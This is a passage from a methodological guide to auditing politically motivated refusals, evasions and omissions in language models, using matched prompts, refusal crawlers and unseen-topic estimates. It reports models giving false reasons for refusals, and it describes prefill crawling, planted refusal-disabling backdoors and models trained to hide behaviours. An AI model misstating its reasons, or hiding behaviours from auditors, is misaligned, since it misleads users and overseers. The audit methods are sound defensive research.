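| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Taiwan does not fit the pattern. It protects political speech well, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, against 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. If local speech laws explained the refusals, Taiwan should have looked like Japan. Its dispute with China seems a likelier reason, which suggests that the models may be responding to how sensitive a subject is, and that restrictive laws are only one thing that goes with sensitivity. (The Board's Taiwan figures for some other models need care. One table gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25%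 there, although the text reports that it refused no critical material at all. The labels on several rows appear to have been swapped.)

### Equal refusals, different verdicts

For the opinion questions, the refusal rate was 41% for both groups of jurisdictions, so an audit that counted only refusals would have found no difference. The Board also compared the verdicts in the replies that gave one. The odds that a model would advise supporting the target were about an eighth as high for restrictive jurisdictions as for permissive ones, and the odds that it would deny there were good reasons to protest were 5.5 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The verdicts on whether the target had done a good job did not differ significantly.

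This is evidence about conclusions, which is what the firm needs, but it needs interpreting. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick gave a verdict on supporting a restrictive government, the verdict was no, and its written reasoning nearly always cited human rights. That advice may simply follow the evidence. But for all five restrictive countries, it also answered that there were no good reasons to protest. This is stranger, because a bad human rights record is a reason to protest as well as a reason to withhold support.

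One possible explanation is that the models were answering whether protesting is safe. Of 232 replies concluding there was no good reason to protest in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% mentioned "risk" in their rationales, compared with 12% of 145 such replies for permissive ones. A test of conclusions therefore needs a question with only one natural reading.

Group averages can also hide a constraint that applies to only part of the group. DeepSeek-V3 took the government's side in all 60 of its opinions on China. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its opinions on China but only 2% of those on Turkey, though both countries are in the restrictive group. These percentages exclude replies without a verdict, so models that seldom refuse dominate the totals. The later section on estimating rates covers the bias this can cause.

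For requests involving violence, refusal rates were again similar, at 94% for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. When a model refuses nearly everything, a matched pair can't show much of a difference.

Matched pairs can also test the reasons models give. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four out of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's President Erdogan, and in one refusal it said, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer against Xi Jinping, saying that it does not produce content attacking world leaders, but it wrote every flyer requested against the leaders of the US, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the UK. An auditor who had read only the refusals might have recorded a general ban on criticising leaders. It is better to treat a model's explanation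 as a hypothesis, and the easiest way to test it is to ask about someone else to whom the stated rule would apply.

The Board suggests that weak differences may come from associations in the training text and more consistent ones from later tuning. Its design could not confirm this, because it could not determine the causes from outputs.

### The same evidence in two countries

The Board asked about real governments, whose records differ. The firm can remove much of that difference by inventing the evidence. Suppose it writes a two-page file on a fictional port official. Bank records show four payments from a shipping company to the official's brother, each within a week of a contract award. Two clerks describe the arrangement, and the official offers no explanation. In the prompt, the firm tells the model that the case is hypothetical and asks it to take the documents as given. The model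 must say yes or no to whether the official probably took bribes before it gives any reasons.

One version names the country with the port, another names one of the other nine countries, and a third names a country that doesn't exist. The firm also writes a file that clears the official, in which the payments repay a documented loan and the clerks withdraw their statements. Results for 100 replies to each version might look like this.

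| Country named | Evidence | "Yes" | "No" | No verdict | Open refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison country | Incriminating | 84 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Invented country | Incriminating | 82 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Country with the port | Incriminating | 31 | 12 | 53 | 4 |
| Comparison country | Clearing | 4 | 90 | 4 | 2 |
| Country with the port | Clearing | 3 | 91 | 4 | 2 |

When the prompt names the country with the port, the share of replies that find the official guilty falls by 53 percentage points, while open refusals hardly change. The model tends to avoid only damaging verdicts on that country's officials, since it still gives a verdict in 94 of 100 replies when the file clears the official.

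A forced verdict is easy to count, but the firm's analysts ask for briefings, and a model that answers "yes" to a direct question may still leave the bribery out of a briefing. The firm should therefore also attach the same files to an ordinary briefing request. If the gap appears only in the briefings, the constraint is on what the model includes without being asked directly.

The closest published test is by Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*. With help from researchers in international law, they wrote 61 scenarios in which one country commits a crime against another, such as an illegal blockade or an attack on civilians. They then swapped the attacker and the target and kept everything else the same, including the generic place names. Seven open-weight models were asked to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker and defend the target, which produced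 5,600 pairs of replies. Another model scored each pair from 0 (even-handed) to 15.

Two replies to the same question always differ a little, so the researchers needed to know how large a difference to expect without any political influence. As controls, they used pairs of fictional countries and pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Separately, the researchers reworded only the opening sentence, which alone produced substantial differences. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to those differences for the pairs in conflict or tension and 0.57 for the controls. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) also found that changing the participants in a dispute could shift a model's judgement, sometimes sharply.

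Abboud and colleagues also found that a model may reject invented evidence for only one of the two countries. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22% of the pairs in conflict or tension, for instance by calling the events factually wrong. Explicitly asking the models to accept the premise made both Qwen3.5 models and MiniMax-M2.7 less uneven, so the firm's prompt should do the same. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score partly because it often refused both versions. A small gap within a pair can therefore mean that a model treats both countries fairly or that it is equally unhelpful about both.

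### How a match fails

Changing one word in a prompt can change much more than one fact in the reader's mind. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this in people. When a survey describes a country as "a democracy", respondents also become more likely to think that it is in Europe. Their support for attacking it may then reflect its supposed location as much as its form of government. If $Z$ is the word that the researcher changes and $B$ is what the respondent believes about the background, a clean comparison requires

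$$B(Z=1) = B(Z=0)$$

Language models have the same problem. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked a model to play a shopper and varied only the price of a product. When they asked it to fill in what the shopper had paid last time and what a competing product cost, both figures rose with the current price. Changing the price had also changed the shop the model was simulating. Its simulated demand first rose and then fell as the price went up, while demand among about 1,000 real people fell steadily.

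In the firm's case, the country's name may carry information about the evidence. If prosecutors in the country with the port are known for forging bank records to ruin rivals, a careful human analyst would also hesitate over the file, and the 53-point drop would partly reflect good judgement. The firm can check this with what Dafoe and colleagues call a placebo test, which asks about something that should be the same in both versions, such as how likely the records are to be forged. If the model's answer is 10% for the comparison country and 45% for the country with the port, the match has failed. The firm can then add that a foreign auditor has authenticated the records and see how much of the gap remains.

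In the surveys, adding details evened out beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. Gui and Toubia found that a stated detail can also weigh too heavily in a model's answer, and they recommend telling the model about the whole experiment instead. That works for simulating shoppers but is risky in an audit. A model told about the comparison might even out its answers, and the analysts' everyday prompts don't mention one. An invented country is a useful control, but Abboud and colleagues caution that it can't fully separate a safety policy from learned associations or doubts about the scenario's plausibility.

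A match can also fail because the same request carries different risks in different countries. A flyer against the king could put someone in prison in Thailand but not in the UK, so a model may refuse to help with the Thai flyer because it could endanger the user. The Board argues that its results could affect protesters in Brisbane who want to speak out about China or Saudi Arabia. However, its flyer prompt placed the protest in the country being criticised, and the Australian internet address may never have reached the model. A better test would vary the target and the place separately, with flyers against the Thai king for protests in Bangkok and Brisbane, and flyers against King Charles for protests in the same two cities. If the model refuses the Thai flyer only for Bangkok, danger to the user is a good explanation, but if it also refuses for Brisbane, the target itself matters. Most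 models refused the limericks, which mention no protest, less often than the flyers, which hints that the protest plays a part in the refusals.

### Requests, wording, language and settings

The kind of request matters as much as the topic. In the Board's study, the same models and countries produced a 20-point gap in refusals when the task was to write persuasive material, but no gap when it was to give an opinion. When the request is for a fact, such as who owns the port, a wrong or missing answer may only show that the model doesn't know. The firm should mostly test the kind of request its analysts make, because a model that won't write protest flyers may still assess a government frankly.

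Each question needs several wordings. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) measured how models judge the behaviour in short stories when the question uses different pairs of opposing terms. The median correlation between two sets of judgements was 0.82 when the terms changed within one model and language, and 0.72 when the terms stayed the same but the model changed. A new wording can therefore change the results almost as much as a new model. The firm could ask in some prompts whether the official is probably guilty and in others whether the official is probably innocent, which would also show whether the model tends to say yes to either question. Each wording has to appear in both halves of its matched comparison.

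The language of a question can also change the answer. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition. *Same question, different history* (2026) examined 20 disputes over who deserves credit for an achievement, such as the invention of movable-type printing. Asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds that a model would credit that claimant. The increase stayed between a factor of 1.5 and 1.9 when the researchers left out any one dispute.

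An auditor who asks about each country only in its own language can't separate the effect of the country from that of the language. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) criticises a psychology study for using Chinese to simulate Chinese participants and English to simulate Americans. Asking about both countries in both languages avoids this problem. The user's apparent location should be separated from language in the same way. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varies the language of the prompt independently of a sentence in which the user names a home country.

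Most interfaces let the user set a temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the firm would not see how often the model gives other replies. At higher settings a single reply is unreliable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using four temperatures and five random seeds. The decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. For one of the models, a single reply matched the majority decision 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. Larger models may be more consistent, and replies to a borderline political question may vary more than replies to a request for a bomb recipe. The firm should test at the temperature its analysts use and repeat every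 prompt. The number of repeats depends on the error rates it can accept, which a later section covers.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer places before every conversation, can create or hide a gap. The Board used one that told the models to be helpful and follow the user's instructions exactly, which probably made refusals rarer. Abboud and colleagues used none. The firm should run its pairs both with and without its own system prompt, treating the run with the prompt as the main test because that is the setup its analysts rely on. A gap that disappears without the prompt comes from the firm's own instructions, perhaps from a line asking for diplomatic language. If the service runs filters, the firm should leave them on for the main test, since they are also part of that setup.

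### AI Watchman and when to repeat an audit

Models can change without notice. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman to track these changes. They started with 401 topics from the Pew Research Center and added 20 that censors often remove from the Chinese internet. They then collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and translated them into Chinese. About every two weeks, the system prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, using both languages for DeepSeek. Every week, it also runs the English pages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter. Because the text of each page stays fixed, a change in refusals can't come from a change in the question.

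Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but varied greatly by subject. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics sensitive in China, and GPT-5 refused 0.4%. The stated reasons were as unreliable as in the Board's study. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, including a refusal to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, although it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

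Two changes stood out in the summer of 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on a topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the filter showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% a week later. OpenAI had announced neither change. Each topic had only about ten pages at most, and GPT-5's rise on abortion came from just two.

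One reply per page every two weeks can suggest a change but not confirm it, so Dai and colleagues repeated some of the abortion prompts 100 times. GPT-4.1 openly refused the page "Abortion", one of those behind its recent rise in refusals, 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements", a page it had previously repeated, in 75 of 100 runs. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page that served as a control. A page with an 88% chance of refusal is unlikely to have avoided refusal in several earlier rounds by luck, so the model's behaviour had very probably changed. It is less certain that OpenAI had changed a policy. Texas was passing a law on abortion pills that week, but the researchers say they can only speculate about a connection.

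The firm could copy this arrangement on a small scale by running perhaps 20 of its matched pairs, along with a few control pairs on harmless subjects, every two weeks. A full AI Watchman round, with nearly 19 million tokens of input, cost about $10 for DeepSeek and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Twenty short pairs would need far fewer tokens. If the gap between the two countries changes and the controls don't, the firm would repeat the affected pairs many times before drawing a conclusion.

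The firm should run the full audit straight away after a new model version, a change to its system prompt, or an election, war or new law in a country it covers. It should request a dated version of the model where the developer offers one, because a name ending in "latest" can point to different models over time. It should also send both halves of each pair in the same session. If it tests the comparison country in May and the country with the port in June, a model update between the two can look like a constraint.

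## Searching for refused topics that nobody listed

A fixed set of questions, however carefully matched, covers only the topics its writers thought of. The risk firm suspected the country with the port only because its analysts already knew something about it. The model may also refuse to discuss a banned church or a border dispute in one of the other nine countries, but no analyst has thought to ask about them.

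In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) define refusal discovery as finding every topic that a model refuses to discuss, without access to its training data. An auditor can't do this by trying topics one at a time, because the possible topics are endless. Rager and colleagues instead get the model to suggest topics, then check whether it refuses them.

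### The Iterated Prefill Crawler

The Iterated Prefill Crawler works much like the crawlers that search engines use to find new web pages by following links from known ones. It first puts a single seed phrase, "a sensitive topic", into a prompt. It also writes the start of the model's reply, which the model continues with a list of related terms. The crawler keeps the first ten because longer lists tend to repeat terms.

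Many of these terms will repeat earlier ones in different words, so the crawler removes duplicates. It translates Chinese terms into English, tidies the text, and turns each term into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It drops a term if its embedding is too close to the embedding of a term already in the collection. Rager and colleagues chose the cut-off using 154 pairs of terms they had labelled by hand as duplicate or distinct.

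The crawler then tests each new term by having the model write six requests for help with it and sending those requests back to the model. The term counts as refused if the model declines to write or to answer at least half of them. Refused terms become seeds, and the crawler picks one at random to start the cycle again. Sensitive terms tend to lead to related ones, so the crawl gradually spreads from its vague beginning. When it ends, a language model groups the refused terms into topics.

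The test is essential because a model can easily list a topic that sounds forbidden but that it would discuss. An early version of the crawler put each term into a stock question, such as "What do you think of X?" This caught refusals on subjects like fraud but missed those that depend on how a user asks, such as refusals to state a personal preference. The crawler began to catch these once the model wrote the requests instead.

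The rule of three refusals in six works best for topics that a model refuses consistently. If the model refuses 70% of requests about a topic, and the six requests are independent, the crawler will count the topic as refused 93% of the time. If the model refuses 30%, the crawler will do so only 26% of the time. Analysts who lose three briefings in ten to refusals would want to know about that topic. The firm could run a longer test whenever at least one of the six requests is refused, and a topic with a 30% refusal rate would trigger that test 88% of the time.

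### A test against a known list

To measure how much the crawler misses, Rager and colleagues tested it on Tulu-3-8B, a small open model whose refusals they already knew because its developers have published its safety training data. The data cover 36 topics. With a limit of 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 83% of them. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model directly, in various ways, what it refuses to discuss. This found 77% of the topics and used prompts more efficiently.

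The crawler found 31 topics according to the paper's abstract, but the counts in the results table add up to 30 for the crawler and 28 for simply asking. The right figure for the crawler is probably 30, since 30 out of 36 gives the reported recall of 0.83.

Both methods found all 16 topics that concern harm, such as hate speech, fraud and violations of privacy. Only the crawler found subjective questions and requests for a kind of output that the model can't produce. Both methods missed six topics:

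- requests that run into limits on style and length
- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- four kinds of request that treat the model as if it were human, which the paper labels as expressing curiosity, asking for recommendations, sharing a challenge and sharing a dream

The six are ways of asking rather than subjects like fraud, so a model that is listing sensitive subjects is unlikely to mention them. Rager and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that the crawler finds only behaviour the model can describe, and that a model may systematically refuse a topic without having learned to describe it as forbidden. It is also possible that Tulu answers some of these requests despite its training, in which case there was no refusal to find.

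Two extra topics are a poor return on the extra prompts. The crawler was much more useful on models whose training data are secret.

### DeepSeek-R1, R1-1776, Llama and Claude Haiku

DeepSeek-R1-70B and Perplexity's R1-1776-70B are both derived from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which was trained further to produce reasoning models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Rager and colleagues crawled both of them, the original Llama and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. All four refused to help with hacking, fraud and harassment. They differed on 12 categories of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, protests, human rights and censorship.

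| Model | Method | Party-sensitive categories refused, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Simply asking | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Crawler | 11 |
| R1-1776-70B (8-bit) | Crawler | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Crawler | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Crawler | 0 |

Simply asking worked nearly as well as crawling on Tulu, but on DeepSeek-R1 it missed almost all the political topics. One possible reason is that Tulu's refusals mostly concern harms that any model could list from general text about AI safety, and such a list would not include the Chinese political system.

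Llama refused none of the 12 categories, so DeepSeek-R1's refusals almost certainly came from its later training. The crawl can't show whether anyone intended them. Rager and colleagues point out that an auditor would need the training data to rule out an accident.

Perplexity, an AI search company, had trained R1-1776 to remove this censorship, and a fixed set of test questions had suggested that it succeeded. Rager and colleagues crawled an 8-bit version, whose weights were stored with less precision to save memory. When they sent 50 prompts from this crawl to the full-precision version, its replies on politically sensitive topics were very different. For example, it described the Tiananmen Square protests, which the 8-bit version refused to do. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the 8-bit version, although the company had evaluated the full-precision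 version during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. A deployer should therefore search the exact version it uses, because results from the same model at a different precision may not apply.

When DeepSeek-R1 refused a question, its reasoning often stopped as soon as it had begun. In a balanced set of 300 replies, about 144 of the 150 refusals had this cut-off reasoning, but so did about 96 of the 150 other replies (recall 0.96, precision 0.60). Some of those 96 were short answers to harmless questions. Others were longer replies that followed official Party positions, which an auditor would also want to find. Cutting off the reasoning does not usually cause a refusal by itself. When the researchers forced it on 100 harmless questions, DeepSeek-R1 refused only three.

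The crawler doesn't count replies that follow the Party line as refusals. If DeepSeek-R1 responds to a question about Taiwan by calling it an inalienable part of China, the crawler treats the topic as permitted. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes recent Chinese models that change the subject, leave information out or repeat state narratives. A search for open refusals would find little in a model that always responded in these ways. The next section covers how to recognise such replies.

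The crawler works only with services that let the user start the model's reply. According to the project page, Anthropic's service allowed this, but OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's did not. A firm using a service without this feature can still ask the model about its refusals.

### Asking a model to predict its refusals

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested four models on 300 requests. The requests covered ten topics, including weapons, drugs, fraud and hate speech, at five levels of harm from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request had two paraphrases. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the request in a new conversation that did not include the prediction. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, grouped by how often the model refused the request and its paraphrases.

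| Actual refusal rate | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| 20–40% | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| 60–80% | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| 80–100% | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| All requests | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |

Predictions were least accurate for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Some of this error is unavoidable because the outcome is partly random. Llama's low score, however, came from predicting far too many refusals.

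Errors were most common at level 4, the requests that Gondil had labelled "likely harmful". Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong about 20.7% of these, compared with 9.0% at level 3. The level 3 requests were supposed to be borderline, but only 0.3% were refused, so a prediction of compliance was nearly always right. At level 4, the refusal rate was 57%.

These scores are less impressive than they look. If models refuse almost nothing at levels 1 and 2 and almost everything at level 5, then someone who predicted a refusal for every request at levels 4 and 5, and for none below, would be right about 93% of the time. That matches Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy and beats GPT-5.2's. The models may be judging how harmful a request looks, as an outsider would, with little special knowledge of their own behaviour.

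Predictions are still a good source of candidates, because checking a false alarm takes only a few requests. Claude Sonnet 4 suits this purpose well because it missed only 3 refusals, though it raised 60 false alarms. GPT-5.2 missed 55 refusals, and 80% of its errors had the highest confidence rating, so checking only the predictions it was unsure about would miss most of its errors.

The main weakness of this evidence is that all ten topics were familiar harms. Nothing in it suggests that a model would predict an unusual political refusal, and DeepSeek-R1's answers about itself suggest that it would not. Gondil also showed the models each request, and predicting whether they would refuse it is easier than naming their refused topics unaided. The firm can use this easier task by supplying its own list of topics. It might collect the headings of every encyclopedia article about its ten countries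 and ask the model to predict a refusal or an answer for each. The firm would then test all the predicted refusals and a random sample of the rest.

### Searching the model's internal activity

If the developer has released the weights, an auditor can look for unusual behaviour without relying on the model's own description of it. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared pairs of models by breaking down their internal activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Their method learns one set of features for both models but reserves some for each model. A reserved feature can help reconstruct only that model's activity, so it points to something the other model may lack.

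In OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, this turned up a feature that controls copyright refusals, which the researchers had not known to look for. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe, citing copyright concerns. In Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model, they found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, as they had expected from the crawler's results.

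The Qwen3-8B feature appeared every time Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the training, but narrower features, on subjects such as Hong Kong's political status, appeared only in some runs. Most of the features that the method assigned to one model reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers therefore recommend using the method as a first screening, followed by tests of the model's behaviour.

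In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to trigger a rare behaviour, so the copy doesn't learn it, and the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. They then rank 518 groups of prompts by the size of this difference. A ranking with all the relevant groups at the top scores 1 on their scale.

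For political censorship in Qwen2.5, the method scored 0.54 or 0.30, depending on how it measured the difference, compared with about 0.16 for a random order. It scored between 0.80 and 0.91 for two models in which other researchers had planted a secret phrase that switches off refusals. An auditor reading down the Qwen2.5 list would probably find the censored topics fairly early, but mixed with many irrelevant ones.

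Another way to use the weights is to train a model to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model. They then trained an adapter, a small addition to the weights, that makes each copy report the behaviour planted in it. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An AI investigator equipped with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. However, the adapter got a model with 52 related behaviours to report only 16 of them, which suggests it may not give a complete list of refusals.

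Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that introspection adapters missed some planted behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter detected all seven behaviours in their test and roughly halved the rate of false reports. However, it needs the fine-tuning dataset as well as the model, and deployers seldom have the dataset unless they did the fine-tuning themselves.

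Fine-tuning a model may accidentally change what it refuses. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to report such side effects, using 213 fine-tuned models and 13 categories of safety behaviour. The adapters also worked to some extent on models and categories outside their training data. However, the auditor has to ask about a particular category, so the adapters are better suited to checking a list of categories than to adding to it.

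### Estimating what a search has missed

Whichever method the firm uses, it will want to know how many refused topics are still missing from its list. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture. If the two catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish, and $m$ fish appear in both, the estimated total is

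$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Software engineers apply the same idea to the faults that independent inspectors find in a program, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) note in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*.

The Tulu experiment lets us check this estimate against a known total. The crawler found 30 topics, and simply asking found 28 of those 30. The estimated total is therefore $30 \times 28 / 28 = 30$, which would mean that the search was complete, but the true total is 36.

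The formula fails here because it assumes that the two methods find topics independently. If they did, only about 23 of the 28 topics would have been among the crawler's 30, and the chance of finding all 28 there would have been about one in 70,000. But both methods depend on the model to name what it refuses, so they tend to miss the same topics. A firm that didn't know the true total would see a perfect overlap and might well stop searching.

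A better second method would make different errors from the first. The firm could use its analysts' complaints about refusals, or an outside list like the 421 topics behind AI Watchman. Suppose a crawl finds 40 refused topics, an outside list finds 25, and ten appear in both. The estimated total is 100 (40 × 25 ÷ 10). The firm has found 55 different topics, so about 45 remain. If both methods tend to find well-known controversies, the true total is probably higher.

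With just one search, the firm can still learn something from how often each topic turned up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to do this at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014). If $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of topics seen exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be a new topic is about

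$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a crawl of the model's outputs finds 500 mentions of refused topics, covering 120 different topics, 40 of which appear only once. The next mention has about an 8% chance (40/500) of being a new topic. Rager and colleagues' crawler discards duplicates, so the firm would have to count them before it does.

This estimate, which Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe as a cautious upper bound, is cautious only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common software defects, 50 reports gave an average estimate of 8.1%, slightly above the true average of 7.7%, but the estimate matched or exceeded the true value in only 57% of trials. A firm that runs one crawl should therefore allow for a true value above its estimate.

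Chance affects the unseen share less as the sample grows. With 500 independent observations, a bound from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) puts the probability that the unseen share exceeds its average by ten percentage points or more at under 1%. But the observations in a crawl are not independent, because each seed leads to related topics. A crawl can keep returning to the same few subjects, so new topics seem to have run out when the crawl has not reached the others.

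The estimate also depends on what counts as one topic. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the formula to items from language models' output, grouping them by shared words. When the grouping was too fine, nearly every item counted as unique, and the estimated chance of a new item stayed close to 100%. In the firm's crawl, if 25 of the 40 topics seen once turn out to be rewordings of more common ones, the estimate falls from 8% to 3%. Rager and colleagues found that no single cut-off separated duplicates from distinct terms well, so they had a language model do the final grouping.

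To estimate the number of missing topics, the firm can use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, whose 1984 paper on the subject is among the sources of *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024). If $S$ is the number of topics found so far and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice, the total is at least about

$$S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If many topics have turned up once and few twice, the search has probably only begun to reach the rare ones. With 120 topics found, 40 seen once and 20 seen twice, the formula gives $120 + 1600/40 = 160$, so at least about 40 are missing.

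Neither formula can account for topics that the search could not reach. A topic that the model never names is a truncated observation and doesn't affect any of the counts. A random sample from an outside list avoids this problem, at least for the topics on the list. Suppose the firm has 5,000 encyclopedia headings and the model predicts that it would refuse 300 of them. The firm tests those 300, then tests another 300 drawn at random from the remaining 4,700. If the model refuses none of the second group, the firm can be 95% confident that it refuses at most about 1% of the 4,700, or 47 headings. Testing 1,500 of the 4,700 without a refusal would lower the limit to about nine headings.

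## Recognising refusals, evasions and omissions

The crawler and the matched pairs only work if the firm can tell a refusal from an answer. That is easy when a reply is only an apology, but a model can also write four fluent paragraphs without answering the question. Suppose the analysts ask who controls the main port and how they got control. Court filings show that the president's family owns the operating company, which won its contract without a tender. There are at least eight ways a reply could fail to tell the analysts this.

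| Type of reply | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I can't discuss who owns this port." |
| Canned message | "Let's talk about something else", in the same words for many different questions |
| Change of subject | Three paragraphs on the port's cranes and cargo |
| Heavy hedging | "Some observers might see possible links to political circles, but this is hard to establish." |
| Official narrative | "The port belongs to the people, and the president's reforms have made it a success." |
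| Partial answer | The company's name, with a note that the model won't comment on the owners |
| Omission | The company's name and a history of the contract, with nothing about the owners |
| False statement | "The Ministry of Transport owns and runs the port." |

Open refusals, canned messages and partial answers are censored observations, while omissions are truncated ones. False statements replace the withheld information with something untrue. A reply can fit more than one type. For example, an official narrative about the port will usually also leave out the family, so the firm should record every type that applies.

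### Classifying what a reply delivers

Whether a reply is labelled a refusal should depend on all of its content, not just its opening words. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared two ways of counting refusals. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, so a search for such phrases put its refusal rate at 32.8%, while two other models that judged the content put it at 20.9%. Anthropic's Opus 5 refuses more conversationally, so the phrase search gave a lower rate (7.0%) than the judges did (11.5%).

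Phrase lists also go out of date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, new models from the same companies did so in 0% to 4%.

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and separately labelled whether each reply did the task, what reason it gave if it didn't, and how it worded the refusal. The models declined 77% of the requests. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. Separate labels are useful because a model can change its stated reason without changing what it withholds, and matched comparisons have already shown how unreliable stated reasons are. The percentages probably don't apply to political questions, since the requests were for harmful help,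 such as with violent crime.

*Refusal Steering* uses a much broader definition of refusal. Its judge, a language model with long written instructions, looks for twelve kinds of avoidance:

- direct refusal
- refusal with an offer of something else
- distorted facts
- a sanitised version of the request
- pretended ignorance
- extreme vagueness
- a narrower or different topic
- purely hypothetical language
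- moral lecturing
- praise of leaders or official policy in place of an answer
- dismissal of the question as incorrect
- nonsense

One example in the instructions is a reply about Tiananmen Square in 1989. It describes the lanterns, dancers and dumplings of that year's New Year celebrations but never mentions the protests. By this definition, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B refused 92% of 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics. A phrase search would have missed many of these replies.

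However, the judge's final verdict is only "refusal" or "not refusal", so the 92% may include apologies, propaganda and even garbled text, which is a malfunction. The firm could use similar instructions but also record the category. It should rename "pretended ignorance" as "claimed ignorance", because the reply alone doesn't show whether the model is pretending.

### The largest count of evasive replies

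In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues translated 1,118 sensitive statements and questions into 13 languages, sent them to 15 models through internet connections in 12 countries, and collected over 700,000 replies. They call outright refusal "hard moderation" and subtler avoidance "soft moderation". They divide soft moderation into five groups: evasive responses, excessive disclaimers, incomplete information, false or misleading information, and changes of topic. They report ten types within these groups but list twelve labels.

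Three language models voted on whether each reply was a refusal. To detect soft moderation, the researchers used two of those models and a classifier they had trained. The classifier found soft moderation in 54% of replies, Gemini in 16% and ChatGPT in 17%.

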